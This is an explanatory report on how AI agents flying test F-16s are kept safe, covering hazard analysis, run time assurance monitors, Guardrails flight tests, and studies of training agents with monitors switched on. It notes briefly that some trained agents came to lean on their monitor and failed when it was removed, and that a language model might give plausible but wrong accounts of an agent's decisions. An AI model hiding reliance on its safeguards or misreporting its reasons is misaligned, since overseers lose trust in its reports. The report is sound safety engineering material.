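A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident in unfavourable circumstances. Hobbs and colleagues list six. The aircraft may come too close to another aircraft or the ground, go out of control, leave its permitted airspace, or manoeuvre too violently for the pilot or airframe. It may also lose its recorded data or fail to carry out the planned test. Each hazard gives a safety constraint, which is a rule against it.

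The analysts then draw a diagram of every controller, human or machine, showing the commands it sends and the information it receives. They consider four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller may send it in the wrong situation, fail to send it, send it too early or too late, or keep sending it for too long or too short a time. If any of these could lead to a hazard, the analysts call it an unsafe control action, work out how it might happen, and write a requirement to prevent it.

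### A correct answer that arrives too late

One chain from the study begins with a collision and ends with a limit on computing time.

| Step | In Have Leash |
|---|---|
| Accident | Someone dies or an aircraft is lost |
| Hazard | The wingman comes too close to the leader |
| Safety constraint | The wingman must keep the minimum separation |
| Unsafe control action | The monitor sends a necessary correction too late |
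| Scenario | The monitor's calculation runs past its time slot |
| Requirement | The monitor must be able to finish within part of the slot |

The monitor here is the run time assurance system. It checks each command from the neural network, changes it if necessary and sends the result to a device called the control selector, which passes it to the aircraft. This must all happen within one frame, a fixed time slot that repeats many times a second.

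Suppose there are 50 frames a second and the wingman is closing on the leader at 100 feet per second. It closes two feet in each frame, so a single late correction does little harm. But the monitor may need the most time when the leader and the airspace boundary both limit the corrections it can choose. If the monitor overruns for 25 frames in a row, the wingman closes another 50 feet, perhaps while still following an old command to turn towards the leader. An analysis that looked only for broken parts would probably miss this, because nothing has broken and the monitor may even have calculated the right correction each time, but too late.

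The requirement does not say how much of the 20-millisecond frame the monitor may use, so the engineers might set a limit of 10 milliseconds. They would then run the monitor on the flight computer, feed it the most difficult positions they could construct and record the longest calculation time. If the monitor usually took 3 milliseconds but sometimes took 14, it would fail. The calculation would still fit within the frame, but the computer also needs time to send the command and record the data. The monitor would have to go back to its designers, even if the agent had worked correctly.

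As a backup, Hobbs and colleagues also require the control selector to alert the safety pilot and hand over control if it receives no signal from the monitor.

Many other chains begin with two parts that don't fit together. The monitor might send a speed of 500 feet per second to a selector that works in knots, which would treat it as 500 knots, or about 844 feet per second. The crew might also switch the monitor off and then on again when the wingman is already too close to the leader, so the control panel has to check the separation and warn them first.

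The study lists five requirements for the signal from the neural network to the monitor, and sixteen for the signal from the monitor to the control selector. The main requirement for the network's behaviour is that developers train it with penalties for unsafe flying, with the monitor active, or both. Neither method guarantees safe commands, so the plan has to work even if the network issues unsafe ones. This lets testers fly an agent that nobody fully understands, but safety then depends much more on the monitor's design.

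STPA gives no probability for any of these chains, and the analysts can still overlook one. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as an early stage of research and leave later designers to decide how often the monitor may miss a danger or step in unnecessarily.

### Protections that share parts

The collision monitor, the safety pilot and an envelope monitor protect the wingman during the test. The envelope monitor operates the safety trips, which disconnect the agent if a quantity such as speed, g-force or the wing's angle to the airflow passes its limit.

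These protections can interfere with one another. For example, the wingman might need a 5-g turn to avoid the leader, but the envelope monitor might disconnect the agent at 4.5 g. That would also disconnect the collision monitor mid-turn and suddenly give the pilot control of an aircraft still on a collision course. The collision monitor therefore has to find manoeuvres within the envelope limits. Hobbs and colleagues do not settle how much margin it needs to avoid ending tests unnecessarily.

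The agent and both monitors also use the same reports of the aircraft's position and motion, so one bad sensor could mislead all of them. The safety pilot's view out of the window is the most independent check in the plan. However, the pilot's command to take over passes through the envelope monitor, and a fault there could block both the automatic disconnection and the pilot's switch. The study therefore requires the envelope monitor to give the pilot control if the monitor develops a fault.

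Some dangers are left entirely to the pilot. The collision monitor takes no account of jet wash, the disturbed air behind the leader, so it could steer the wingman away from a collision and into air that makes it lose control. The developers therefore train the agent to follow several softer rules:

- Within 500 feet horizontally, keep the wingman's nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail and stay no higher than the leader.
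- Between 100 and 300 feet, close at less than 10 feet per second.
- Stay at least 50 feet from the path the leader flew during the past minute.

The automatic systems do not enforce these rules, and the safety pilot has to know that. Staying below the leader helps the pilot keep it in sight. The plan is written for a safety pilot in the front seat of the X-62A, but on the 2022 flights the safety pilot sat in the back, where the view is different. A team would need to recheck such a rule for the seat the pilot uses.

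Several people can stop the test. The control room chooses each exercise and can end it, and an engineer or test pilot aboard the wingman switches the agent on and off. The leader's pilot can also call a halt, but the wingman's safety pilot has the final say on safety. The hazard analysis also covers the safety pilot's errors. This pilot may take over too late if distracted, or take over too early and waste the test if unfamiliar with the automatic limits. The team therefore has to explain those limits before every flight.

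### From a computed leader to a live one

Hobbs and colleagues would test the monitor before relying on it to control the network. A scripted controller can deliberately fly the wingman towards the leader or the boundary, so the team does not have to wait for the network to make a mistake. The team would test separation and the airspace boundary separately, then together. The remaining objectives cover two versions of the network, one trained without the monitor and one with it.

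A computer-simulated lead aircraft costs less than a real one, and having a person fly it from a ground simulator adds some human variation without putting a second aircraft in the air. But neither kind of simulated leader produces real jet wash, and the safety pilot cannot see either one. The first flight with a live leader therefore adds new hazards while also testing the pilot's visual check.

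The team must also run every flight scenario in simulation first. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a later simulation of this kind, in which a monitor controlled a trained network on a model of the X-62A built from flight-test data. The researchers had to tune the monitor to prevent violations.

The flight restrictions reduce the number of problems the monitor has to handle. Daylight and clear weather let the pilot see the leader, and the altitude band keeps the aircraft away from the ground, so the monitor does not need to detect terrain. The leader flies a planned route and does not try to surprise the wingman. The formation has only two aircraft, and they face no enemy.

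The assumption that no other traffic will come close is weaker. Civilian pilots may fly in parts of the airspace around Edwards Air Force Base without talking to the test team. The plan relies on the safety pilot to notice them, and assumes that someone will notice any other condition the team has not prepared for. A successful test would support flying again under the same restrictions, but not at night or in crowded airspace.

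### Who clears the aircraft to fly

Before a flight, someone has to judge whether the modified aircraft is airworthy and whether the remaining risk of the test is acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues planned to use their analysis in an assurance case, a written argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. Reviewers could send such a case back if it included a hazard that no requirement covered or a requirement that nobody had tested.

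VENOM's ground tests took months and covered the aircraft's engine and systems, the new equipment, the recording instruments, routine maintenance and overall airworthiness, according to King (2026), in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The modified aircraft first flew in June 2026 to show that they were still safe with the new equipment, and an agent took control only in July. King's article does not name the board or officer who approved either step.

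The first F-16s for the project arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in April 2024 and took more than two years to reach their first flights. An established test aircraft can be ready sooner. Kohler reports that in 2026 the X-62A team completed ground testing for two programmes within three months. One programme added an agent from an outside developer and tested stronger rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

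### Why engineers can reload an agent within hours

On the X-62A, an agent's commands go through the jet's simulation system. The system works alongside the original flight control computer rather than replacing it, according to *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* by Calspan, which helps operate the system. Once the system disconnects, the crew flies the jet with normal F-16 handling.

This reduces how much the team has to approve again after changing the agent. If the safety trips work for any command that reaches them, they should work for commands from the next version too. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the trips' design for its quick turnaround between versions, and reports no airworthiness or safety problems from it. In December 2022, engineers switched between the laboratory's agents and DARPA's in minutes. The crew could also change between versions of the same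 agent in the air, according to Valpiani in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*.

But safety trips react only to what they measure. An agent can fly into another aircraft without exceeding any limit on speed, g-force or angle, so a new version can be dangerous even if the trips work perfectly. The team needs separate protection against collisions.

It is also unclear how completely the X-62A programme separated its agents from flight-critical software. Kohler calls the 100,000 or more lines of code that the team changed "flight-critical". He may mean any software that helps control the aircraft, including the agents. If he also means the software that keeps the aircraft flying when an agent fails, the separation was less complete than the laboratory's account suggests.

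### The VENOM kit

VENOM applies the same idea to F-16s not designed for experiments. Its Autonomy Kit connects an agent to the flight controls and mission systems "without changing the jet's core software", Valpiani says in a DARPA announcement (2026). The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control.

The kit can use the F-16's existing flight computer for steering, but an agent also needs to control engine thrust, so VENOM adds an automatic throttle (The Aviationist, *Last F-16 Set for VENOM Autonomous Aircraft Modification Arrives at Eglin*, 2025).

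Leaving the core software unchanged has a large practical advantage because the Air Force has long experience with how it behaves. If each new agent required changes to the software, engineers would have to show every time that it could still keep an unstable jet flying. With the kit, they can concentrate on the connection, the switch and the limits on the agent's commands.

DARPA calls the connection "novel" but gives few details of how it works. Its announcement does not explain, for example, what happens if the switch fails or if the kit sends a valid command at the wrong moment. The hardware-in-the-loop tests should address such cases, but the public accounts describe the purpose of those tests rather than their results.

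### A common architecture for uncrewed jets

The Air Force has built a similar separation into the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a common standard it uses for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. A-GRA divides the software into flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which decides what the aircraft should do. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, and another company can supply the mission autonomy, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025).

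Colonel Timothy Helfrich explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that every aircraft that follows the standard must have flight autonomy, and all mission autonomy must be able to connect to it. If an operator orders a take-off, for example, the mission software passes the order to the flight software, which carries it out. Shield AI says its mission software must be able to fly both competing prototype jets in simulation, even though the Air Force assigned it to only one for flight tests.

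The Air Force and its partners have also produced standard interfaces, reference code and a software development kit, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The manufacturers are still responsible for fitting the two kinds of software together. The Air Force calls this approach "mission autonomy sold separately" because it can buy the agent from one company and the aircraft from another.

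Accounts of A-GRA differ somewhat on how much testing it avoids. The 2025 presentation says that it "minimizes" the effect of new software on airworthiness. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* says that it allows rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness". The first claim is easier to defend, because mission software can send a valid order to fly towards another aircraft even though it does not move the control surfaces directly. Unless the flight software checks for collisions, a change in the mission software can make the whole system less safe.

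Estimates of the time the architecture saves vary. The official portal, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, says developers can move agents between aircraft in hours instead of months. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting its agent to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. The portal's estimate may be for loading an agent that engineers have already adapted to the aircraft.

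A common connection also doesn't guarantee that an agent will perform well. The simulated fights in *BVR Sim* showed that a policy can depend heavily on the controller beneath it, so testers need to assess each combination of agent and flight software, even if both meet the standard.

### Debriefing and retraining

After a flight, engineers and test pilots discuss what the agent did. Shield AI says its teams consider whether the agent made the right decisions at the right time and whether pilots could predict them. On early X-62A flights, the pilots found that the agent closed too aggressively on its opponent when trying to fire the gun. The company's published entry criteria do not include a measure of closing speed.

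The pilots suggested limiting the agent's closing speed according to its distance from the other aircraft. Shield AI does not publish the exact rule, but a simple one might limit the speed in feet per second to a tenth of the distance in feet. The agent could then close at up to 300 feet per second from 3,000 feet away, and up to 100 feet per second from 1,000 feet away. At its current closing speed, it would always be at least ten seconds from a collision. Engineers added the constraint to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no measurements.

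Debriefing depends on good flight data, which is why the Have Leash analysis treats lost data as a hazard. Debriefing may be harder with uncrewed jets, because no pilot was on board to describe what happened. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit developing tactics for these jets, wants to use a large language model to explain why an agent acted as it did. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this capability is still in development. A trained network does not normally record reasons for its actions, so the language model could give a convincing but wrong explanation.

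The retrained agent then starts again in simulation. Shield AI revised its agents between flights instead of waiting for formal test events, but does not list the checks that each revised version had to repeat. A team with only a few hours can run many simulated fights and some bench tests, but it cannot redo months of hazard analysis and ground testing, so it has to rely on the aircraft's existing limits to contain any new fault.

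Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software, might make these revisions faster. MIT's *How novice coders can develop AI programs for military applications* describes an Air Force project in which a cadet with no coding experience tried to write a working program with the help of chatbots, though the program was not for controlling an aircraft. In the accounts of the X-62A by Shield AI, Kohler and the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers or their teams make the changes. None of the three accounts mentions coding agents, which leaves open whether the engineers used them.

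## Automatic safety limits: the proofs and the flight tests

Developers can load a retrained agent overnight because other software on the aircraft will stop it if it flies badly. On the X-62A, the oldest of this software is the safety-trip system, which monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, according to The Air Current, and the 2022 upgrade for machine learning left it unchanged.

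Besides airspeed and the wing's angle to the airflow, such a system may monitor roll angle, roll rate and control surface positions, according to the Have Leash analysis by Hobbs and colleagues. It may also monitor load factor, the force on the aircraft and pilot measured in multiples of their normal weight (g).

The aircraft's motion continues briefly after a trip. At a roll rate of 120 degrees per second, it will roll another 60 degrees in half a second if nothing slows it. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot for DARPA's dogfighting programme. He told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He also said that every flight test so far had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16. The trips don't detect collisions, so they aren't enough to support his claim when another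 aircraft is close.

Each trip also ends the exercise, so an agent that keeps reaching a limit produces little useful data. Developers would prefer a monitor that corrects the agent and lets the exercise continue.

### Filtering, switching and latching

The general term for such monitors is run time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the same monitor can supervise a human pilot or a trained agent, because it needs only the aircraft's state and the intended command.

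Monitors differ in how they intervene. If an agent ordered a steep descent just above the lowest permitted altitude, a filtering monitor would change the command only as much as necessary, perhaps to a shallower descent. A switching monitor would ignore the command, fly a prepared climb and return control once the danger had passed. Either might intervene and withdraw many times in a minute. A latched monitor would keep control until the aircraft met a stated condition, such as level flight 2,000 feet above the limit.

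Filtering disturbs the agent least, but the monitor has to calculate how much of each command is safe. Latching is easier to predict but takes more test time. In the Have Leash analysis, Hobbs and colleagues class the safety trips as a switching monitor. In practice the trips also resemble a latched monitor, because the human pilot flies until the crew switches the agent back on.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

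The Air Force already lets a switching monitor take control from its fighter pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. It uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it.

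Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, called three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system is designed to act late. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground deliberately, and they would soon stop trusting a system that interrupted them. But acting late leaves little room for error. In the Arizona dive, the jet was losing about 900 feet a second, so a half-second error in the prediction would have used up about 450 feet of altitude.

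According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated and may be several years old. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, so the official figure is best read as a minimum. The US Navy will also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

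The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those deaths. The rescues support the first part of the case for automatic monitors, that a simple manoeuvre at the right moment can save an aircraft whose pilot is doing nothing. However, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that two pilots who had passed out in separate incidents woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The rescues are weaker evidence for the 98% figure, because a list of rescues leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

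An agent is harder for a safety monitor to handle than an unconscious pilot. It keeps sending commands, and it may fly at the edge of a limit for minutes at a time because it scores best there. The monitor therefore has to calculate continuously how close to the limit the aircraft can safely fly.

### Why height above the floor is not enough

Engineers start by writing each limit as a safety function, *h*, which is zero or positive when the aircraft obeys the limit and negative when it doesn't. For an altitude floor of 18,700 feet,

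*h* = altitude − 18,700

An aircraft at 19,700 feet has *h* = 1,000 whether it is flying level or diving steeply. In a steep dive, however, it may be unable to avoid dropping below the floor a few seconds later.

A simple model of flight with level wings, which *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* also uses, gives the height needed to pull out. An aircraft diving at an angle *θ* loses height at *V* sin *θ*, where *V* is its speed. If it pulls *N* g, its nose comes up at a rate of (*g*/*V*)(*N* − cos *θ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the height lost until the aircraft is level gives

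height lost = (*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*N* − cos *θ*)/(*N* − 1)]

The table applies this to an aircraft that starts at 19,700 feet, flies at a constant 700 feet per second and immediately pulls 4 g.

| Dive angle | Height lost | Lowest altitude | Margin above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 77 ft | 19,623 ft | 923 ft |
| 30° | 665 ft | 19,035 ft | 335 ft |
| 45° | 1,418 ft | 18,282 ft | −418 ft |
| 60° | 2,346 ft | 17,354 ft | −1,346 ft |

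All four aircraft are 1,000 feet above the floor, but no maneuver within the 4 g limit can keep two of them from going below it. Even the aircraft in the 30-degree dive stays above the floor only if it starts to pull up at once. If it starts one second late, it loses another 350 feet and drops 15 feet below the floor.

Engineers therefore distinguish the allowed states, where *h* is at least zero now, from a smaller safe set, where the aircraft still has some manoeuvre that keeps *h* at or above zero from now on. The 30-degree dive with an immediate pull is in the safe set, while the 45-degree dive is only in the allowed set. A safety proof for a monitor has to show that every flight that starts in the safe set stays in it under the monitor's control. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant.

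### The barrier condition

One way to keep an aircraft inside a set is to limit how fast it may approach the edge. The barrier condition is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number chosen by the designer. If *α* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may sink at up to 100 feet per second, and one 100 feet above it at up to 10. At the floor itself the permitted sink rate is zero. An aircraft that always obeys this rule can get closer and closer to the floor but never cross it. A larger *α* allows faster approaches and leaves less time to correct a mistake. When *h* satisfies certain conditions that let the controls enforce this rule, engineers call it a control barrier function.

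Altitude alone doesn't satisfy those conditions, because moving the stick does not change the sink rate instantly. It changes the load factor, which gradually raises or lowers the nose, which then changes the sink rate. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* describes several ways round this. In one of them, the designer defines a further function,

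*h*ₑ = rate of change of *h* + *αh*

and applies the barrier condition to *h*ₑ as well.

An aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor and sinking at 60 feet per second, with *α* still at 0.1, has *h*ₑ = −60 + 100 = 40, so the rate of change of *h*ₑ must be at least −4. This requires an upward acceleration of at least 2 feet per second squared, or about 1.06 g in nearly level flight. A filtering monitor that chooses the closest safe command would pass an agent's request for 1.5 g unchanged and raise a request for 0.9 g to 1.06 g.

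In a worse position, the same calculation might call for 12 g, which the aircraft cannot deliver. The proofs in the 2024 study on collision avoidance and geofencing place no limits on commands. The study notes that capping commands at what the aircraft can do loses the guarantee, so it relied on tuning instead.

### How Guardrails blends commands

Guardrails, the monitor flown on the X-62A in September 2024, avoids impossible commands by always keeping a backup manoeuvre available as an escape. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. Because the turn is level, it also stops a climb towards an altitude ceiling or a descent towards a floor.

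A level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ* requires 1/cos *φ* g and has a radius of *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*). At 700 feet per second, an aircraft banked at 60 degrees pulls 2 g and has a turn radius of about 8,800 feet. At 75 degrees it pulls nearly 3.9 g and the radius is about 4,100 feet. An aircraft heading straight for a geofence travels one turn radius towards it before flying parallel to it, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. At this speed, an aircraft limited to 4 g has to begin turning most of a mile away.

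During the flight, Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. It records the smallest value of *h* along the predicted path, which can be called the recovery margin, *m*. The aircraft must also end the manoeuvre in a condition from which it can stay safe. The software then mixes the two commands:

*u* = (1 − *λ*) × pilot command + *λ* × backup command

The weight *λ* is e^(−*βm*) while the margin is positive and 1 when the margin reaches zero. *β* sets how close to the limit the backup takes over. With an illustrative *β* of 0.01 per foot, *λ* is less than 0.01 at a margin of 500 feet, so the pilot notices nothing. It is about 0.37 at 100 feet and 0.82 at 20 feet. If the pilot pushes for 0.5 g and the backup command is 1.5 g, the aircraft receives 0.87 g at 100 feet and 1.32 g at 20 feet.

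To leave the safe set, the aircraft would have to cross its edge, where the margin is zero. There, *λ* is 1 and the aircraft receives only the backup command. By definition, an aircraft with zero margin can still complete the backup manoeuvre without breaking a limit, so the backup keeps it in the set. The proof puts almost no restriction on the pilot's commands, but it requires that the backup manoeuvre works from everywhere in the set, that the aircraft starts inside the set, and that the equations describe the aircraft.

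The study models each geofence as a straight line, so after the turn an aircraft could fly directly away from it forever. On a closed range, the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite boundary, so the backup would have to end in a path the aircraft can repeat indefinitely, such as a circle.

The equations greatly simplify how an F-16 flies. They treat the jet as a point moving at constant speed through still air, always in the direction its nose is pointing. They assume that roll rate and load factor move smoothly towards their commanded values, quickly at first and then more slowly. The state consists of only eight numbers, which keeps the prediction fast enough to run in flight. The team had already tried the approach on quadrotor drones, one of which stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual wall.

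### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The team flew Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot gave all the commands that Guardrails had to correct, and no AI agent took part.

In one test, the monitor had to keep the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. This was the simplest protection, since Guardrails capped the commanded load factor at 4 g. The team wanted to spare the pilot discomfort and avoid setting off the jet's own safety trips.

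The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Starting just below 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling, then descended and tried to push through the floor. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and *λ* stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control. When he turned away from a limit, *λ* fell quickly and he could fly freely again.

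Next, the pilot flew straight at a geofence. About 25 seconds into the recorded run, Guardrails began to bank the jet, which turned until it was flying alongside the boundary. Once the jet had settled, the pilot tried for roughly 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side. By then the backup had nearly all the control, and the jet held its course.

The later tests combined these limits. In one run, the pilot approached the geofence while descending towards the floor, and Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees. He tried to turn into the boundary for about half a minute, flew away, then turned hard towards it again with the nose down. This time he reached the floor and the geofence at nearly the same moment. He pulled back sharply, and Guardrails let him pull up but capped the command at 4 g. Another experiment lasted ten minutes and included several similar attempts.

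Deliberate attacks are much better evidence than gentle flying, because the pilot could look for the combinations most likely to cause trouble. But an agent could do things a person can't, such as reversing a full roll command many times a second. The proof allows for a wide range of commands, but the model leaves out much of how the aircraft responds to them, and very rapid commands might expose more of what it leaves out. Only tests with an agent, or with software that imitates a badly behaved one, would show whether they do.

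### Overshoot and oscillation

The study reports a 100% success rate, but also that the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. At 4.3 g, for instance, the safety function *h* = 4 − *N* would be −0.3, which is unsafe by the study's own definition. The success rate is therefore 100% only if small violations are treated as acceptable.

The simplified model explains why the team did not prevent them. In that model, load factor approaches its commanded value ever more slowly. If the response time is half a second and the pilot commands 4 g from level flight, the load factor reaches 2.9 g after half a second, 3.6 g after one second and 3.95 g after two. It never exceeds 4 g, so limiting the command seems to be enough. In a real F-16, the tail surfaces rotate the nose, which changes the wing's angle to the airflow and so its lift. The nose has momentum and can swing slightly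 too far, which pushes the load factor past the commanded value.

Exceeding the 4 g limit by a few tenths of a g did not endanger anyone, because an F-16 and its pilot can tolerate much more. The same error would matter if the limit were close to the airframe's real strength. The team suggests either setting the commanded limit lower or using a better model and treating load factor like the other limits. If flights showed overshoots of up to 0.4 g, for example, engineers might cap the command at 3.6 g.

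The jet also bobbed gently up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, most clearly at the floor. The blending formula explains this. In the example where the pilot commands 0.5 g and the backup commands 1.5 g, the blended command is 1 g when *λ* is one half. The aircraft sinks above the height where that happens, because the pilot's command dominates, and climbs below it, because the backup dominates.

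But the aircraft can't settle at that height immediately, because a new command takes time to change the load factor, more time to move the nose, and still more to change the height. By the time the aircraft returns to the balance point, it is climbing, so it overshoots. Then *λ* falls, the pilot's push takes effect, and the cycle repeats.

The team could have reduced the bobbing by letting the backup take over more completely near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Designers might choose differently for an agent, since it doesn't need to feel in control. Guardrails also began to intervene rather far from the floor, which left some of the permitted airspace unused.

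### What the proof leaves out

The Guardrails proof covers the limits the team wrote down, provided that the model is accurate and the aircraft starts in the safe set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues stress that guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for some error by planning for the worst case within a stated range. Suppose that in the 30-degree dive, a commanded 4 g may deliver as little as 3.5 g. The recovery then needs 794 feet instead of 665, so the designer has to shrink the safe set. The new proof still depends on the real error staying within the stated range.

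During the Guardrails flights, the jet sometimes lost speed rapidly. None of the monitor's limits covered speed, and the model had no equation for it. A hard turn creates a lot of drag, so a monitor can enforce the altitude, boundary and load factor limits while the aircraft slows towards a stall. The team proposes limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow to prevent this. The monitor also had no limit on distance from other aircraft, which the team lists as future work.

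A safety monitor that has been proven correct can still fail if its measurements are wrong. If the altimeter reads 400 feet too high, the monitor can hold the indicated altitude at 18,700 feet while the jet flies at 18,300. Taiwan lost an F-16V at night on 6 January 2026 after its pilot reported a fault in the mission computer. He could not see his flight path or determine his altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS because its analogue flight controls would first have needed new wiring and a special flight computer.

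Many people in Taiwan asked whether the system would have saved him. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that it would not have worked if the mission computer had failed, because it uses that computer's data. This is one expert's opinion, given days after the loss, but the dependence he describes is a general problem, because the faults most likely to disorient a pilot or an agent can also disable the monitor.

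A monitor also doesn't ensure that the agent flies well. An agent could circle just under the ceiling in every fight and lose them all without breaking a limit. It could even fly so close to its limits that the monitor controlled the aircraft most of the time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues regard run time assurance as an addition to some existing confidence in the main controller, which developers still have to establish by other means.

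### Training with the monitor switched on

Developers can also run the monitor during training, which affects what the agent learns. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied this effect by training 880 agents to balance a simulated pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft had to arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the monitor enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached. After training, the researchers tested each agent with the monitor on and off.

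Some agents had come to depend on the monitor. The table gives success rates for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation and a switching monitor that predicts whether its backup controller can still keep the system safe. The penalised agents lost a small amount of reward each time the monitor intervened during training.

| Task and training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no penalty | 100% | 100% |
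| Pendulum, penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |

The 92% and 34% come from the same agents. Because the monitor brakes for it, an agent never faces the consequences of going too fast and has little incentive to learn to brake. The penalty adds that incentive. In three dimensions the penalised agents did well with or without the monitor, but in two dimensions they still needed it, and they did worse than unpenalised agents when it was on. Agents trained with identical settings from different random starting points varied a great deal, and only some became dependent on the monitor. A developer therefore can't assume a penalty has worked without testing the particular agent.

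Across their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistently good results by training without a monitor and penalising violations of the safety limits. In Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues similarly suggest ending a training run whenever the simulated aircraft would set off a safety trip. The agent is not rescued and loses any reward it could still have earned.

Two later studies make a stronger case for keeping the monitor on in training. In *FAITH (2026)*, agents trained without their safety filter performed worse when they had to work with it, because they had not adapted to its corrections. They were also slightly less safe, perhaps because they proposed more unsafe actions. *Learning When to Act (2026)* describes agents that choose how long to wait between control updates. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, the monitor's protection let them wait an average of 0.308 seconds,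 compared with 0.167 seconds without it.

These results are consistent with each other if what matters is whether the monitor will always be there. An agent that will never fly without its monitor may as well learn to use it. Assuming the monitor will always be there is risky on a test aircraft, because a fault or a crew member may switch it off, and engineers may replace it with a different version. All three studies also used simulated tasks much simpler than flying a fighter, so they show that an agent can come to depend on its monitor, but not how common this would be in an F-16 agent.

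Have Leash's planned comparison of networks trained with and without the monitor would test this directly. Testers can check more easily by running the finished agent in simulation with the monitor off and by counting how often the monitor intervenes in real flight. An agent that stays within every limit only because the monitor corrects it every few seconds needs more training.

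## Flights of trained agents with a safety pilot aboard

In the Guardrails flights of September 2024, all the commands the monitor could correct came from a human pilot. By then, trained agents had been flying the X-62A for nearly two years, protected by the jet's older safety trips and a safety pilot. The publicly known campaigns differ mainly in what the agent encountered in flight.

| Campaign | Date | Agent's task | Opponent or target |
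|---|---|---|---|
| First X-62A agent flights | December 2022 | Fight at close range and beyond visual range | Simulated aircraft |
| Air Combat Evolution dogfights | September 2023 | Fight at close range | Crewed F-16 |
| Have Remy | Reported February 2026 | Evade a missile | Simulated missile |
| HAVE HEAT | April 2026 | Intercept an aircraft using infrared data | T-38 jet trainer |
| HAVE HOLIDAYS | April 2026 | Fly an outside developer's agent and test added safety rules | Not stated |
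| VENOM | July 2026 | Control an ordinary F-16 in flight | Not stated |

### Simulated opponents in real air

Agents from two programmes shared 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's agents fought one-on-one beyond visual range, and DARPA's fought at close range. All opponents were simulated. Because engineers could swap agents in minutes, crews sometimes finished tests for both programmes within hours of each other.

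EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the close-range agents, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Each flight contained many test points, which are planned exercises with a set starting position and aim. The testers varied the starting positions and opponents, and simulated the weapons.

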